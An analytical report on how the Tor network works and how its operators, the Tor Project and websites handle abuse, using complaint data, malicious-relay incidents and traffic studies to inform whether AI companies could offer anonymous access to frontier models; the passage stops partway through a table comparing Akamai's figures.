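# What Tor's record of handling abuse shows about anonymous access to frontier AI models

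## How Tor works and what the comparison with AI access asks

Tor is a free network that lets people use the internet without revealing where they are connecting from. Users install Tor Browser, which passes each connection through a chain of relays (servers that volunteers run around the world) before it reaches a website. They don't need to open an account or show identification. The Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, celebrated its twentieth year in December 2026 at an online event, *State of the Onion 2026*.

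Some companies that sell access to frontier models, the most capable current AI models, now ask certain users for government ID. Tor has carried traffic since the early 2000s without any such check and has had to deal with the resulting abuse. Its record is therefore relevant to whether AI companies could let people use their strongest models anonymously and still control misuse. How relevant it is depends on how Tor works and what each party can see.

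### Origin and size

Tor began as a military project in the 1990s, when David Goldschlag, Mike Reed and Paul Syverson at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed onion routing to hide the addresses of internet messages as well as their contents. Encryption alone hides what a message contains, but the companies carrying it still need to know where it is going, much as a postal service needs the address on an envelope. Collier, in *The Secret History of Tor*, gives the example of a CIA spy who sends a message home from abroad. The local internet provider cannot read the message, but it can see that it went to the CIA's servers and infer that the sender is a spy. Onion routing hides the addresses under layers of encryption that different relays remove in turn.

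If only the Navy had used Tor, any connection to the network would have pointed to the Navy. Its spies needed a crowd of ordinary users to hide in, and they needed outsiders to run the relays, or nobody who distrusted the Navy would have joined. Tor therefore had to be open to strangers for technical reasons as much as on principle. An AI model works equally well for one customer whether or not anyone else uses it, so AI companies would need a different reason to allow anonymous access, such as their customers' need for privacy.

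*Tor* (Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson, 2004) described the design that the network still broadly follows. The network then had 32 relays on two continents. The Tor Project's status page, *Consensus Health* (2026), listed 9,420 running relays on 13 November 2026. That count was taken around the time of a denial-of-service attack (a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm servers) that was straining the relays, according to *Tor Updates DoS Defenses Again as Relay Attacks Continue* (Kovacs, 2026). 1AEO's *Tor Network Health Dashboard*, published by a relay operator, showed relays in 78 countries on 14 November. About 28 percent of the relays were exit relays, which connect to outside websites.

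Users are harder to count, since there are no accounts. *Tor is Powered by you* (arturom, 2026), a fundraising post on the Tor Project's blog, reports an average of more than four million users at any given moment from January to September 2026. The Tor Project's *Reproducible Metrics* page explains the method. Every Tor client periodically requests a fresh list of relays, and many relays report how many of these requests they answered. The Tor Project scales these reports up to the whole network and divides by ten, assuming that an average client makes ten requests a day, compared with about fifteen for one that stays connected around the clock.

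The result is an average number of clients connected at once. The Tor Project cannot tell whether the same people stay on all day or new ones keep replacing them, so the number of separate people who use Tor in a day could be much higher. According to the Tor Project's *Users* page, the figure also excludes everyone who connects through a bridge, an unlisted entry point that helps people in countries that block Tor.

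### One web request through three relays

When a user wants to read an article on a newspaper's website, the Tor software on her computer first picks an entry relay, a middle relay and an exit relay. The software and the entry relay agree on a secret key through a Diffie–Hellman handshake, an exchange of numbers from which they can both compute the key but an eavesdropper cannot. The software then runs a second handshake with the middle relay through this encrypted link, and a third with the exit relay through the first two relays, so that it shares a separate key with each. Dingledine and colleagues designed each handshake so that the relay proves its identity while the user proves nothing about herself.

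The software then cuts the request into cells of 512 bytes and encrypts each cell three times, first with the exit relay's key, then with the middle relay's and last with the entry relay's. The entry relay removes the outer layer and passes the cell to the middle relay, which removes the next layer and passes it to the exit relay. The exit relay removes the last layer, finds the newspaper's address and opens an ordinary connection to it. The article comes back along the same path, with each relay adding a layer and the user's software removing all three.

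| Who | User's internet address | Site she visits | What she sends and reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her internet provider | Yes, and that she is using Tor | No | No |
| Operator of the entry relay | Yes | No | No |
| Operator of the middle relay | No | No | No |
| Operator of the exit relay | No | Yes | Only if the site itself does not encrypt |
| The newspaper | No, only the exit relay's address | Yes | Yes |
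| The Tor Project | No, only estimated totals by country | No | No |

Nobody in the table has both the user's address and the site she visits. But the newspaper receives everything she sends it, and if she logs in, it knows which subscriber is reading. Tor's designers wanted this to be possible, and Dingledine and colleagues write of services that are anonymous to the network yet "authenticated to the responder". Collier notes that Facebook runs a Tor-only version of its site so that people under authoritarian governments can reach it. A person who logs in there is hiding from her government and internet provider, but not from Facebook.

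If a user does not log in, Tor limits how much anyone can piece together about her. The software regularly switches to a new circuit, or path through three relays, so an exit relay can link only a limited number of her requests to each other. In the 2004 design, the software checked once a minute whether to switch.

Tor Project staff look for malicious relays and remove them. However, according to the project's *How to contribute bandwidth to Tor safely*, they cannot by design see or control what individual users do. The relays and the user's software also delete the keys for each circuit after use, so a person who seizes a relay next month cannot decrypt traffic recorded today.

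Tor's designers acknowledged from the start that its protection has a gap. Someone who can watch both the user's connection and the traffic leaving the exit relay can match the two by timing and volume, without decrypting anything. Such observers may be fewer and better placed than the spread of relays suggests. Wang and Cho (2026), in *Who Carries Tor?*, found that from 2015 to 2025 Tor persistently depended on a small number of the large networks that carry internet traffic between smaller ones. The danger comes from governments and big carriers, and the gap doesn't help an ordinary website identify a visitor.

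### How the software finds relays

The user's software needs a trustworthy list of relays from which to pick three. A handful of directory authorities produce this list, and their servers' addresses are built into Tor. The Tor Project's *Introducing Bastet, Our New Directory Authority* describes the volunteers who run them as people its staff know personally. Each relay uploads a signed description of itself, including its keys and its exit policy, a published list of the addresses and ports it will or will not connect to. Every hour the authorities vote on which relays make up the network and sign a single document, the consensus, which all clients download. On 13 November the eight authorities' counts of running relays ranged from 8,920 to 9,483, and the consensus listed 9,420.

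Everyone must get the same list of relays. An attacker who could give one user a different list could distinguish her from other users by the relays she chose, which is why the Tor Project's *Outline* of the system discourages users from changing the default authorities. The directory is the closest thing Tor has to a central point of control. Its authorities can drop a bad relay, but they can't drop a user because they have no list of users.

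### How an onion service hides its server

Tor can also hide the location of the server at the other end of the connection. A site that uses this feature is called an onion service, and people can reach it only through Tor. The Tor Project uses the example of a newspaper that sets up an anonymous tip line. The newspaper's server first builds circuits to several relays, which act as introduction points where visitors can leave a message for it. It then signs a list of these relays and uploads it through Tor to a store that other relays maintain.

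A source who has the tip line's address fetches that list and checks the signature. Her software picks another relay as a rendezvous point and tells the server about it through an introduction point. The server then builds its own circuit to the rendezvous point, which connects it to the source's circuit. The full connection runs through six relays, three chosen by the source's software and three by the server, and neither side learns the other's location.

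The service still has a lasting identity. Its address is a 56-character string that encodes its public key, so visitors can be sure they have come back to the same service without knowing who runs it. The operator can also turn people away while keeping the service's location hidden. The Tor Project's *Protocol overview* describes an option that lets only visitors who hold a key the operator has approved in advance find the service's introduction points.

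### Three levels of access

"Anonymous" can describe quite different arrangements, as public transport shows. An airline that checks passports gives identified access, because it knows every passenger's legal identity. An unregistered city travel card gives pseudonymous access. The transit company can see every trip made with the card, and can block it, without knowing who holds it. A passenger who pays a bus fare in coins has unlinkable access, because the company cannot tell whether the same person also rode yesterday.

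An AI company that stopped verifying its customers' identities could still require accounts, making its customers pseudonymous rather than fully anonymous. It would keep each account's prompt history, and it could limit the account's hourly use or close it. But without a name, the company would lose much of its ability to stop the same person from opening another account the next day. Removing accounts as well would weaken its defenses against abuse far more, because it would have to judge each request on its own. If one person split a harmful project into fifty innocent-looking questions, they would appear to come from fifty different people.

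Real accounts often fall between these levels. A customer who never shows a passport may still pay with a bank card, and the bank knows who she is. Tor hides one such clue, the user's internet address, but users have to hide any others themselves.

### Four jobs of governance

"Governing access" is also too broad to test against evidence, because it covers at least four tasks and a method can do one well but be useless for another. These tasks are preventing misuse, detecting it, excluding the person responsible, and finding that person afterwards.

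When a spammer posts on a discussion forum through Tor, the forum can prevent some of the spam with a filter. Its moderators can notice the rest because they can read the posts, which the Tor Project cannot do. Excluding the spammer is harder. If the moderators close the account, the spammer opens a new one, and if they block the exit relay's address, they also shut out everyone else using that relay. To find the spammer, the police would need a lead other than the address in the forum's records, because that address leads to a volunteer who does not know who sent the posts.

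Identity checks help mainly with the last two jobs. They make a ban harder to escape and give investigators a name, and the prospect of both may deter some people. Noticing misuse depends on what the provider can read and whether it can connect one request to the next. It can do both without knowing a customer's name, as long as the customer has an account. The case for identity checks therefore rests largely on how much exclusion and later investigation add when a provider already filters and monitors requests, and on how well the checks support them in practice.

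### Why the question arises now, and what Tor can tell

The question matters in 2026 because AI services have begun checking identity while many people still have reasons to avoid such checks. *The future of private browsing...according to Tor users!* (pavel, 2026) reports on a Tor Project survey completed by more than 50,000 Tor Browser users. Some 53 percent said they wanted to avoid surveillance by their internet provider, and more than one in five said their online activity could expose them to criminalization or violence. Respondents chose to take part, and people who use Tor for crime had little reason to say so, so the survey cannot establish how common each use is. Still, thousands of respondents believe they have something serious to lose, and people in that position may have questions for an AI model that they would not ask under their legal names.

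Tor's history can show that certain things are possible, how they are done, and who bears the burden. For example, the conviction of one person who relied on Tor is enough to prove that police can sometimes find an offender who gave no name, though not how many they miss. AI companies cannot take a rate of misuse from Tor, for two reasons. No comparable version of Tor checked users' identities, so nobody can measure how much abuse a check would have stopped. A Tor relay also only carries traffic, while a model produces the work itself.

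An AI company is much more like the newspaper at the far end of the circuit than like a relay operator, who handles encrypted cells, or the Tor Project, which never sees them. Like the newspaper, the company receives the whole request in readable form and decides how to answer. The experience of websites that deal with visitors from Tor will therefore often be a better guide than that of the people who run Tor.

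## The operating record: how Tor and its relay operators deal with abuse

Since neither the Tor Project nor the relay operators know who is using the network, they can't ban a person from it. They can decide where relays connect and which relays may take part. Most of the remaining work of handling abuse falls to websites that receive traffic from Tor and to the companies that rent servers to relay operators.

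### Exit policies

An operator writes a relay's exit policy in a configuration file, one rule to a line. Each rule accepts or rejects connections to certain addresses and ports. A port is a number that usually indicates the kind of service: mail servers deliver to each other on port 25, and encrypted web pages use port 443. A short policy could look like this:

```
reject 192.0.2.10:*
reject *:25
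reject *:6881-6999
accept *:*
```

An asterisk means any address or any port. The Tor software reads the rules from the top and stops at the first one that matches. Suppose the site at 192.0.2.10 has complained about abuse. The first line stops the relay from connecting to it at all. The second line blocks requests to deliver mail, and the third blocks requests to a port that BitTorrent file-sharing programs often use. A request for a newspaper's encrypted website matches none of these, so the last line allows it. If the operator moved "accept *:*" to the top, the relay would connect to everything and the other rules would have no effect.

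An exit relay publishes its policy through the directory. The Tor Project's *Abuse FAQ* explains that users' software reads these policies and avoids exit relays that would refuse the destination. The relay also enforces its policy itself, so a user can't get around it by altering her software.

Operators who write no rules get the default policy. According to the Tor Project's *Which ports are allowed by default on Tor exit relays?*, this policy rejects port 25, the usual ports of several file-sharing programs and a few others, and accepts nearly everything else. The Tor Project blocks only some of these ports to prevent abuse. It blocks port 25, which carries mail, to prevent spam, but it blocks the file-sharing ports because the network can't handle the load.

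Operators can also choose a stricter, ready-made policy with a single setting, which *Modify man page to describe ReducedExitPolicy option* (Chauhan, 2017) added to Tor's manual. This reduced policy accepts a list of common services and rejects the rest. Some operators allow only web browsing and the address lookups it needs. In *Abuse Complaints*, a message to other relay operators, Suchy (2018) wrote that relays with such policies "almost never" draw complaints, though this is one operator's impression.

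The strictest policy is "reject *:*". A relay with this rule passes traffic along inside Tor but never connects to an outside website, so its address doesn't appear in a website's logs as the source of a user's visit. Most relays work this way, which lets volunteers donate bandwidth without having to answer for what users do. Their operators can still have trouble, because some websites block every Tor relay they can find, whatever its policy.

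Exit policies are a blunt way to prevent misuse. A person checking her bank balance and a thief trying stolen passwords both use port 443, so an exit operator cannot allow one and refuse the other.

### One complaint, from website to operator

Suppose someone uses Tor to try thousands of stolen passwords on an online shop. The shop's logs show the address of an exit relay. The shop's owner looks up the address, finds that it belongs to a hosting company and writes to the company's abuse department. The company forwards the complaint to the relay's operator, who rents the server. The operator has no record of who used the relay, so the inquiry usually ends there.

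The Tor Project publishes template replies for operators in this position. They explain that the address belongs to a Tor exit and that the operator can't trace the user, then offer advice for the particular kind of abuse:

| Complaint | Advice to the site |
|---|---|
| Password guessing | Slow it down with CAPTCHAs, tests meant to tell people from programs |
| Forum spam | Let Tor visitors read but not post, or make them register from outside Tor |
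| Suspicious orders | Hold orders from Tor for extra checks |
| Break-in through a software flaw | Update the software, and for serious incidents rely on ordinary police work |

The operator could also block the shop's address, as in the first line of the sample policy. According to the template for password guessing, this would achieve little, because the attacker could leave Tor through any of the other exits. There were about 800 when the Tor Project wrote the template.

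The common advice is that sites should protect themselves instead of "chasing ghosts". This makes sense for the shop, which would be just as exposed to an attacker who didn't use Tor. It also means that the shop, rather than the network that carried the attack, pays for the defense. The Tor Project also asserts that South Korea and China have not curbed cybercrime by tying internet use to people's identities. It offers no figures, and letters meant to placate hosting companies are weak evidence on whether identity checks work.

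*Running a Tor Exit Node for fun and e-mails* (2016) tallies the complaints one volunteer received. Over almost eight months, the relay, on a server that cost €4.90 a month, carried more than 70 terabytes of traffic and generated 2,729 abuse e-mails, or about eleven a day. It blocked only mail and one other port, and allowed file sharing. Two companies sent so many automated copyright notices that the operator wrote a program to answer them. Other complaints concerned comment spam, password guessing and attempts to break into databases. The police never contacted the operator.

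The tally shows that one person could handle the complaints, at least with a tolerant hosting company and some programming skill. It does not measure how much abuse passed through the relay, because copyright companies' software can send notices in bulk, while a fraud victim may never learn which address the thief used and so never complain to its owner. Dividing complaints by traffic gives about one for every 26 gigabytes, which looks precise but is a poor measure of how people behave on Tor.

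An operator's bigger worry is often the hosting company, which can close the account. Suchy described a copyright enforcement company that ignored operators' replies and flooded their hosts with automated notices, hoping the hosts would give up and cut the operators off. The Tor Project's templates include advice on reassuring a host that the server hasn't been hacked and that the host isn't to blame. If the host still demands that the operator turn Tor off, the Tor Project suggests finding a new host.

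### The public exit list

Tor hides which user is visiting a site but not the fact that the visitor is using Tor, so a site that gets too much abuse through Tor can block it altogether. The Tor Project helps sites do this by publishing the addresses of exit relays, both as a downloadable list and through a lookup service that a site's software can query when a visitor arrives. Because exit policies are public, a site can also identify just the relays that would connect to it.

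Sites can use the same list for milder measures. The Tor Project gives the example of Freenode, a chat network where a coordinated group was joining channels and subtly taking over conversations. Freenode began labeling everyone who connected through Tor as an anonymous user. The group could no longer blend in and went back to hiding its addresses in other ways. This removed one advantage of using Tor without banning anyone, although the example doesn't show that the group caused less trouble afterwards.

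An AI company could make a similar distinction without knowing anyone's name. It might let most visitors try a model without an account, but require Tor users to have one or give them a smaller usage allowance.

The drawback is that every Tor user bears the consequences of what a few have done. According to one template, fraud teams often use the exit list to mark every order from Tor as fraudulent. Site owners may not realize what they lose this way, because they tend to notice troublesome visitors and not the many who behave well.

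### Policing relays but not users

The Tor Project polices relay operators through its Network Health team, which looks for relays that are misconfigured or that attack users. The team first works with the operator to fix a problem (gk, 2022, *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network*). If that fails, or if the relay is plainly malicious, the team recommends its removal, which a majority of the directory authorities must approve. The Tor Project is otherwise an open organization, but it keeps some of its detection work secret, as its *Handling bad relays* acknowledges.

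According to the Tor Project's *Tor security advisory*, staff found a group of malicious exit relays in May 2020 that provided about 23 percent of the network's exit capacity. The relays left nearly all traffic alone but interfered with visits to a few cryptocurrency exchanges. When a user opened one of these sites through an unencrypted link, the site would normally have redirected her to its encrypted version. The relay blocked the redirect, so her connection stayed unencrypted and the attacker could read what she typed. If she didn't notice the missing lock icon in her browser, she might then enter her password.

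The Tor Project had the relays removed in May. In June it found a replacement group with about 19 percent of exit capacity and had those relays removed too. In August the pseudonymous researcher nusenu (2020) argued in *How Malicious Tor Relays are Exploiting Users in 2020 (Part I)* that the attacker probably still ran more than 10 percent. Dingledine (2020), one of Tor's original designers, replied on the operators' mailing list that the Tor Project knew of no relays then attacking users. Five days later nusenu reported that some of the suspected relays were running the same attack tools.

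The attacker could keep coming back because anyone can start a relay without proving who they are. When ten new relays appear at a cheap hosting company, Tor's staff can't easily tell whether ten people have volunteered or one person has rented ten servers. Posing as many people in this way is called a Sybil attack.

nusenu suggested an identity check for the most powerful newcomers. The Tor Project would verify the physical address of any new operator who ran more than 0.5 percent of the network's exit or entry capacity. Small volunteers could remain anonymous, and the staff would have only a few addresses to check. The same principle could apply to AI access, with checks only for customers above a certain level of use, provided that the company could stop them from spreading that use over many accounts.

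The Tor Project also considered capping the share of traffic handled by relays whose operators it did not know. Another remedy was to make the attack less profitable, whoever was behind it. In 2022, gk wrote that the next version of Tor Browser would require encrypted connections by default, so a malicious exit relay would be able to read much less traffic.

Even relays can escape notice for a long time. In October 2021 an anonymous tip led the staff to a large group of relays that became known as KAX17 and had been active for months, perhaps years. gk could not say who ran it or why, and attributed the failure to find it sooner to poor tools, a lack of trust among the people involved and too few resources. Conditions for detection were fairly favorable, because the Tor Project can list every public relay and test how it behaves.

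The directory authorities also remove relays for reasons other than malicious behavior. Dejaeghere (2026) describes a policy, first announced in 2019, of systematically removing relays that run outdated software. VPNOverview reported the removal of many relays whose operators had joined a scheme that promised them cryptocurrency.

There is no similar process for users. The Tor Project has rejected suggestions that it build a secret way to trace them into Tor, arguing that all sorts of attackers would target such a tool and that nobody has worked out how to govern its use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, warns in its *Legal FAQ* that exit operators who monitor or record users' communications may break wiretapping laws.

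### Puzzles as a defense against floods

Onion services can't block even an exit relay's address, because their visitors don't connect through exit relays. An attacker can flood a service with introduction requests, the messages visitors send to arrange a connection at a rendezvous point. Each request takes the attacker little work but makes the service build a new circuit through Tor.

*Onions Got Puzzled* (Lee, Kim and Kang, 2025) explains why ordinary defenses don't work well here. The service can't limit requests from one source because it can't tell the sources apart. A CAPTCHA comes too late because the service has to build the circuit before it can show one. Adding servers quickly is also difficult because their locations must stay hidden.

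In August 2023 the Tor Project introduced a defense that asks for computing work instead of identity. It stays off until a service comes under strain and then works as follows:

1. The service publishes a puzzle and a suggested level of difficulty.
2. The visitor's software solves the puzzle and sends the solution with its introduction request.
3. The service checks the solution, which takes far less work than finding it.
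4. It places the request in a queue and answers those that took the most work first.

*Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services* (pavel, 2023) reports that a puzzle initially takes between 5 and 30 milliseconds, depending on the visitor's computer. During a heavy attack, the time can rise to about a minute. A visitor can tolerate that delay for one connection, but an attacker who sends thousands of requests has to solve thousands of puzzles. The CIA's onion service and SecureDrop, a system that newsrooms use to receive documents from sources, have both adopted the defense. New SecureDrop installations turn it on by default, according to SecureDrop's *Tor Proof-of-Work Defense on the Source Interface*.

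pavel describes a solved puzzle as evidence that a user is genuine and not a bot, but this claims too much. A bot can solve puzzles perfectly well, and the work only makes it expensive to send many requests. It would do nothing to stop somebody from asking an AI model a single dangerous question, because that question would cost no more than a harmless one.

The defense also created a weakness. Lee and colleagues found that an attacker could make a service raise the difficulty for everyone without overloading it. On the live network, a handful of ordinary laptops were enough to keep most legitimate visitors from connecting within 60 seconds, compared with a typical wait of about 10 seconds. The attack cost a couple of dollars an hour, less than a hundredth of the cost of a traditional flood.

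The researchers trace this to a trade-off, because a service that raises the difficulty less readily is harder to manipulate but easier to flood. They proposed a setting that lets each service choose its own balance, and the Tor Project acknowledged the problem and began working on a fix. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services (Extended Version)* that changes in the public difficulty level can also help someone with access to large-scale traffic records locate a service's server.

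### The cost to operators

Strangers' traffic leaves Tor from the exit operator's IP address, so the police sometimes mistake the operator for the offender. EFF's FAQ, last reviewed in March 2023, mentions a mistaken raid on a privacy activist's home in Seattle in 2016. It also describes the arrest of Dmitry Bogatov, a Russian mathematics teacher who ran a relay; the authorities later cleared him. For this reason, EFF advises people not to run an exit from home.

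EFF was not aware of anyone who had been sued, prosecuted or convicted for running a relay. It believes running one is legal in the United States, where two laws offer protection. Section 230 shields online intermediaries from many claims over what other people say, with exceptions for criminal law and intellectual property. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects companies that merely transmit material for others from copyright liability. EFF's *Response template for Tor relay operator to ISP* explains that these "conduits" have lighter duties than companies that store material, which must take it down after a complaint. A conduit must still have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. As of EFF's 2023 review, no court had tested the copyright protection in a case about Tor.

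The protection depends on the operator's passive role. An AI company's model composes its own answers, so the company would find it much harder to argue that it is only a conduit.

Courts elsewhere have expected more of operators. In BGH's *Dead Island* (2018), Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a man who ran five open wifi hotspots and two Tor exits on his internet connection. Someone had used the connection to share a computer game in 2013, and the game's owner sued him. He denied sharing it himself. Under the law that applied at the time, the court held him liable for €651.80 in warning costs, whether the sharing had gone through the wifi or through Tor. He had already received warnings about file sharing, and the lower courts had found that he could have blocked file-sharing ports on the exits. Tor lets operators choose their own exit policy, but under this ruling he had a legal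 duty to block those ports.

However, German law had changed by the time of the ruling. The court overturned an order that required him to prevent further sharing of the game, because the new law did not allow such orders against access providers. It sent the case back so that the owner could ask for a narrower blocking measure.

Legal protection doesn't prevent frightening police searches. On August 16, 2024, German police searched the home and office of Kühn, a board member of Artikel 5, a nonprofit that runs Tor exits, as they had done in 2017. Kühn's account, *Artikel 5 e.V* (2024), describes an hour and a half with armed officers in the living room. The officers threatened to take the computers that Kühn's software business depended on, but left with little more than some billing papers. Kühn refused to let the group keep using the address while it ran exits, and the group called a meeting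 to consider whether to stop running them or even dissolve.

Later that year an attacker caused trouble even for relays that did not connect to outside websites. Starting on October 20, hosting companies received complaints that Tor servers were scanning other computers for ways in. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) explains that the complaints were false, because somebody was sending packets to computers around the internet with the addresses of Tor relays forged as the sender. According to CyberInsider's *Tor Relays Targeted in IP Spoofing Campaign Causing Widespread Disruptions*, the leading theory was that the packets imitated remote login attempts. Security software on the receiving computers then automatically reported the apparent sender to its hosting company.

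Most of the targets were relays that refuse all exit traffic, so no Tor user could have used them to scan anyone. The hosting companies could have checked this in the public directory, but some suspended the operators' accounts anyway. Volunteers and security researchers traced the source and got it shut down on November 7. gus wrote that only a few relays had gone offline and that users had noticed nothing, but OCCRP's *Unknown Hackers Crashed the Darknet During the US Election* (2024) reported that some users had lost access. An AI company that suspended accounts based on automated reports would be vulnerable to the same trick.

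Some volunteers stop running exits but keep running their relays as non-exits. mib (2026), who runs relays from a home connection in Denmark, told other operators in June 2026 about having to do this. Nobody has a count of such decisions, and people who leave Tor quietly don't write about it on operators' mailing lists, so the published accounts probably understate the burden.

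## Measurements of abuse and ordinary use through Tor exits

The complaints one operator receives can't show how common abuse is across Tor. Researchers also have trouble measuring it, because watching what people do on Tor would defeat its purpose, and encryption hides much of the traffic leaving exit relays.

Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking*, studied how the rest of the internet reacts to Tor. They counted traffic as undesired if it led someone to complain, blocklist a relay's address or turn a Tor user away. This meant they didn't have to define abuse, but they could only count traffic that someone had noticed and objected to.

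### Three million complaints

Four exit operators gave the researchers their complaint emails. Torservers.net, a large operator that the researchers estimate had 10 to 20 exits, supplied nearly all of them (2,987,017). These emails covered June 2010 to April 2016, and 99.7 percent were copyright complaints, almost all about BitTorrent. More than a million came from a single internet address.

The other operators' exits and ten that the researchers ran received only 12 copyright complaints in total. Singh and colleagues suggest that such complaints became rare because Tor's default exit policy now blocks BitTorrent's usual ports. The three million emails are therefore mostly automated notices from a few copyright companies.

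The remaining 8,370 emails are more informative:

| Kind of complaint | Share |
|---|---|
| Network abuse, such as floods of traffic and infected machines | 38% |
| Attempts to get in without permission, such as password guessing | 26% |
| Automated scanning for open ports or software flaws | 14% |
| Spam by email, in comments or on forums | 9% |
| Harassment, including threats and obscenity | 1% |
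| Other, including unreadable emails and some that reported no abuse | 11% |

Even these shares depend on who happened to complain. Icecat, a publisher of product information, sent about 15 percent of the network abuse complaints, all between November 2011 and December 2012. A wave of password guessing against WordPress sites between September 2015 and May 2016 accounts for 12 percent of the emails that weren't about copyright.

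Still, the first four kinds make up nearly 90 percent of these emails, and all four usually involve a program that makes many connections. The researchers find this encouraging because a site can detect thousands of login attempts without knowing who is making them. They suggest that sites slow down visitors from Tor on sensitive pages such as login forms, and that Tor look for privacy-preserving ways to count visits to a site under attack and slow the traffic to it.

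About a third of the complaint emails mentioned some form of blocking, most often a temporary block of ten minutes to a week. Senders threatened a permanent block in only 18 emails.

### Ten exits built for the purpose

Singh and colleagues gave their ten exits different speeds and exit policies to find out what makes a relay attract complaints. Two had no speed limit and used Tor's default policy. Of the four medium and four small exits, half used the default policy and half used a stricter one that also blocked remote login, chat and some other services. Together the ten exits carried about 3 percent of Tor's exit traffic and received 650 complaints between September 2016 and February 2017.

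Faster exits drew more complaints, with a correlation of 0.98. The stricter of two exit policies blocked more non-web traffic, so web traffic made up 99 percent of connections through those exits and only 31 percent through the others. But the policy had no statistically significant effect on the number of complaints, and the kinds of complaint didn't noticeably differ either. Both policies allowed web traffic, including harmful traffic.

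Some operators have had a different experience. Suchy had the impression that exits limited to web browsing almost never draw complaints, and *Operating Tor Relays at Universities* (Döpmann, Marx and colleagues, 2021) reports "barely any abuse" on the web ports of an exit at the University of Hamburg. The experiment shows that a stricter exit policy does not eliminate complaints, but its ten relays are too few to rule out a moderate reduction.

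An exit at TU Berlin, which Döpmann and colleagues also describe, received four complaints in two years. The volunteer's cheap rented exit received 2,729 in eight months. Tor's software spreads users over exits more or less at random, so the two relays probably had similar users. File sharing, which the volunteer allowed, explains part of the gap. The rest may come from differences in who hosted the relay and who knew where to complain.

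### Complaints per user

Singh and colleagues also compared complaints with the number of users at each exit. They could not count users directly, so they multiplied each exit's share of Tor's traffic by the estimated number of people on Tor at one time. For their own exits this gave 3,051 users and 5.55 complaints a day, or 182 complaints a day per 100,000 users. They present this as the highest rate they found and argue that blocking Tor looks excessive by comparison.

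The same table gives much lower rates for the other operators. The daily rate works out at about 16 per 100,000 users for one exit, 2 for a group of three exits, and 0.3 for an exit called TorLand1. The highest rate in the table is about 600 times the lowest. If Tor assigned users to exits mostly at random, their behavior can't have differed that much from one exit to another, so much of the difference must come from how people complained and how the researchers estimated the number of users.

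The figure of 3,051 users also looks too low. Tor had about two million users at the time, and 3 percent of that is roughly 60,000. With 60,000 users, the rate would be about 9 complaints per 100,000 rather than 182.

The researchers point out that one email can represent an attack of thousands of visits and that many victims never write, so 182 is not an upper limit on abuse either. The number is best read as a measure of how much mail an exit operator can expect, and it suggests that the great majority of users cause none.

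### Are 94 percent of requests malicious?

A year earlier, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince, had reported a far more alarming number. Cloudflare stands between websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and speeding up delivery. In *The Trouble with Tor*, Prince wrote that 94 percent of the requests the company received through Tor were "per se malicious". He meant automated requests designed to harm Cloudflare's customers, such as comment spam, fake ad clicks, scans for software flaws, and bulk copying of a site's content. He added that 18 percent of the world's email spam began with programs that collected addresses through Tor.

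The Tor Project's *The Trouble with CloudFlare* called the 94 percent figure unlikely and asked for the evidence. The Tor Project suspected that Cloudflare had labeled all traffic from an address as malicious if that address had ever sent spam. Cloudflare had said it used data from Project Honey Pot, which runs decoy machines and marks any address that sends them spam. The Tor Project also cited research showing that Cloudflare blocked at least 80 percent of Tor addresses. A new address typically took 30 days to get a bad reputation and kept it for as long as the researchers were watching.

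Prince denied that Cloudflare had counted this way. *Traffic Studies Reveal Complex Picture of Tor's Role on 'Dark Web'* (Lemos, 2016) reports that the company analyzed one week of traffic in March 2016 and recognized bots by several methods, including planting content that only a bot would see. Prince gave only a general description, so outsiders couldn't check the result. He also told Lemos that the figure did not mean 94 percent of users were bad, and blamed "a very small universe of bad actors".

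Both statements can be true if a few users send most of the requests. Suppose 1,000 people use Tor to visit websites that use Cloudflare in one day, and 995 of them are ordinary readers whose browsers make 60 requests each. The other five run programs that each send about two requests a second, or 187,000 a day.

| | People | Requests | Share of people | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readers | 995 | 59,700 | 99.5% | 6% |
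| People running programs | 5 | 935,000 | 0.5% | 94% |

The numbers are invented, but a computer can easily send more than two requests a second. The last column shows how much of a site's incoming traffic is junk, but the column before it is more relevant to whether Tor users deserve access. Cloudflare had no way to fill in that column.

Now suppose these 1,000 people leave Tor through ten exits. The five programs switch to a new circuit every ten minutes or so, and by evening each of the ten addresses has carried some of their traffic. A company that marks an address as bad after one malicious request will have marked all ten, so all 995 readers now arrive from bad addresses. If the company then made the error that the Tor Project suspected, and counted every request from a bad address as malicious, it would conclude that 100 percent of the requests from Tor were malicious, even if the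 programs had sent only a handful each.

Whatever method Cloudflare used for its statistic, it judged visitors partly by shared addresses. Prince explained that the company gave every address a threat score based on the requests coming from it. He compared a Tor exit to a coffee shop that only hackers visit, whose wifi address soon gets a bad reputation. If an ordinary customer walked in, Cloudflare could usually recognize her browser from its good behavior on other sites and let her through. It couldn't do that with Tor Browser, which is designed to make one user look like another, and Prince wrote that trying to get around this would be "creepy". Cloudflare could therefore judge Tor users only by the exit's address and the content of their requests.

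Cloudflare therefore often made Tor users solve CAPTCHAs. Prince had the company's own offices blocklisted so that staff would find out how annoying this was. The Tor Project replied that some users got stuck in endless CAPTCHA loops, and that people who paid for internet access by the minute could not afford them. Cloudflare began to let each customer decide how to treat Tor visitors, although most customers could not block them completely. It also proposed anonymous tokens that would let a user prove just once that she was not a bot.

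### Why other companies got different figures

Other security companies published estimates that seem incompatible with Cloudflare's. Distil Networks, which blocks bots, found that 48 percent of requests from Tor and other proxies broke its rules, according to Lemos. Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, put the share of attacks at about 0.3 percent.

The main reason is that Akamai and Cloudflare counted different things. Akamai looked only for attempts to exploit flaws in a web application, for example by typing database commands into a search box. Cloudflare would have counted a program that copied a shop's entire catalog as an attacker, but Akamai would not have. Akamai also left out floods of traffic and looked only at unencrypted web requests, as *Traffic Statistics of a High-Bandwidth Tor Exit Node* notes.

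Akamai's figures are still useful because it compared Tor with everyone else by the same standard. Fifield (2016), in *The Akamai slide Alec posted*, copied out the underlying numbers for the Tor Project's mailing list and found that Akamai had misprinted some percentages by a factor of 100:

| Source | Legitimate requests | Malicious requests | Malicious for every legitimate one |
|---|---|---|---|
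| Tor exits | 228,436,820 | 596,042 | 1 in 380 |
| Everyone else | 534,999,725,930 | 46,530,841 | 1 in 11,500 |

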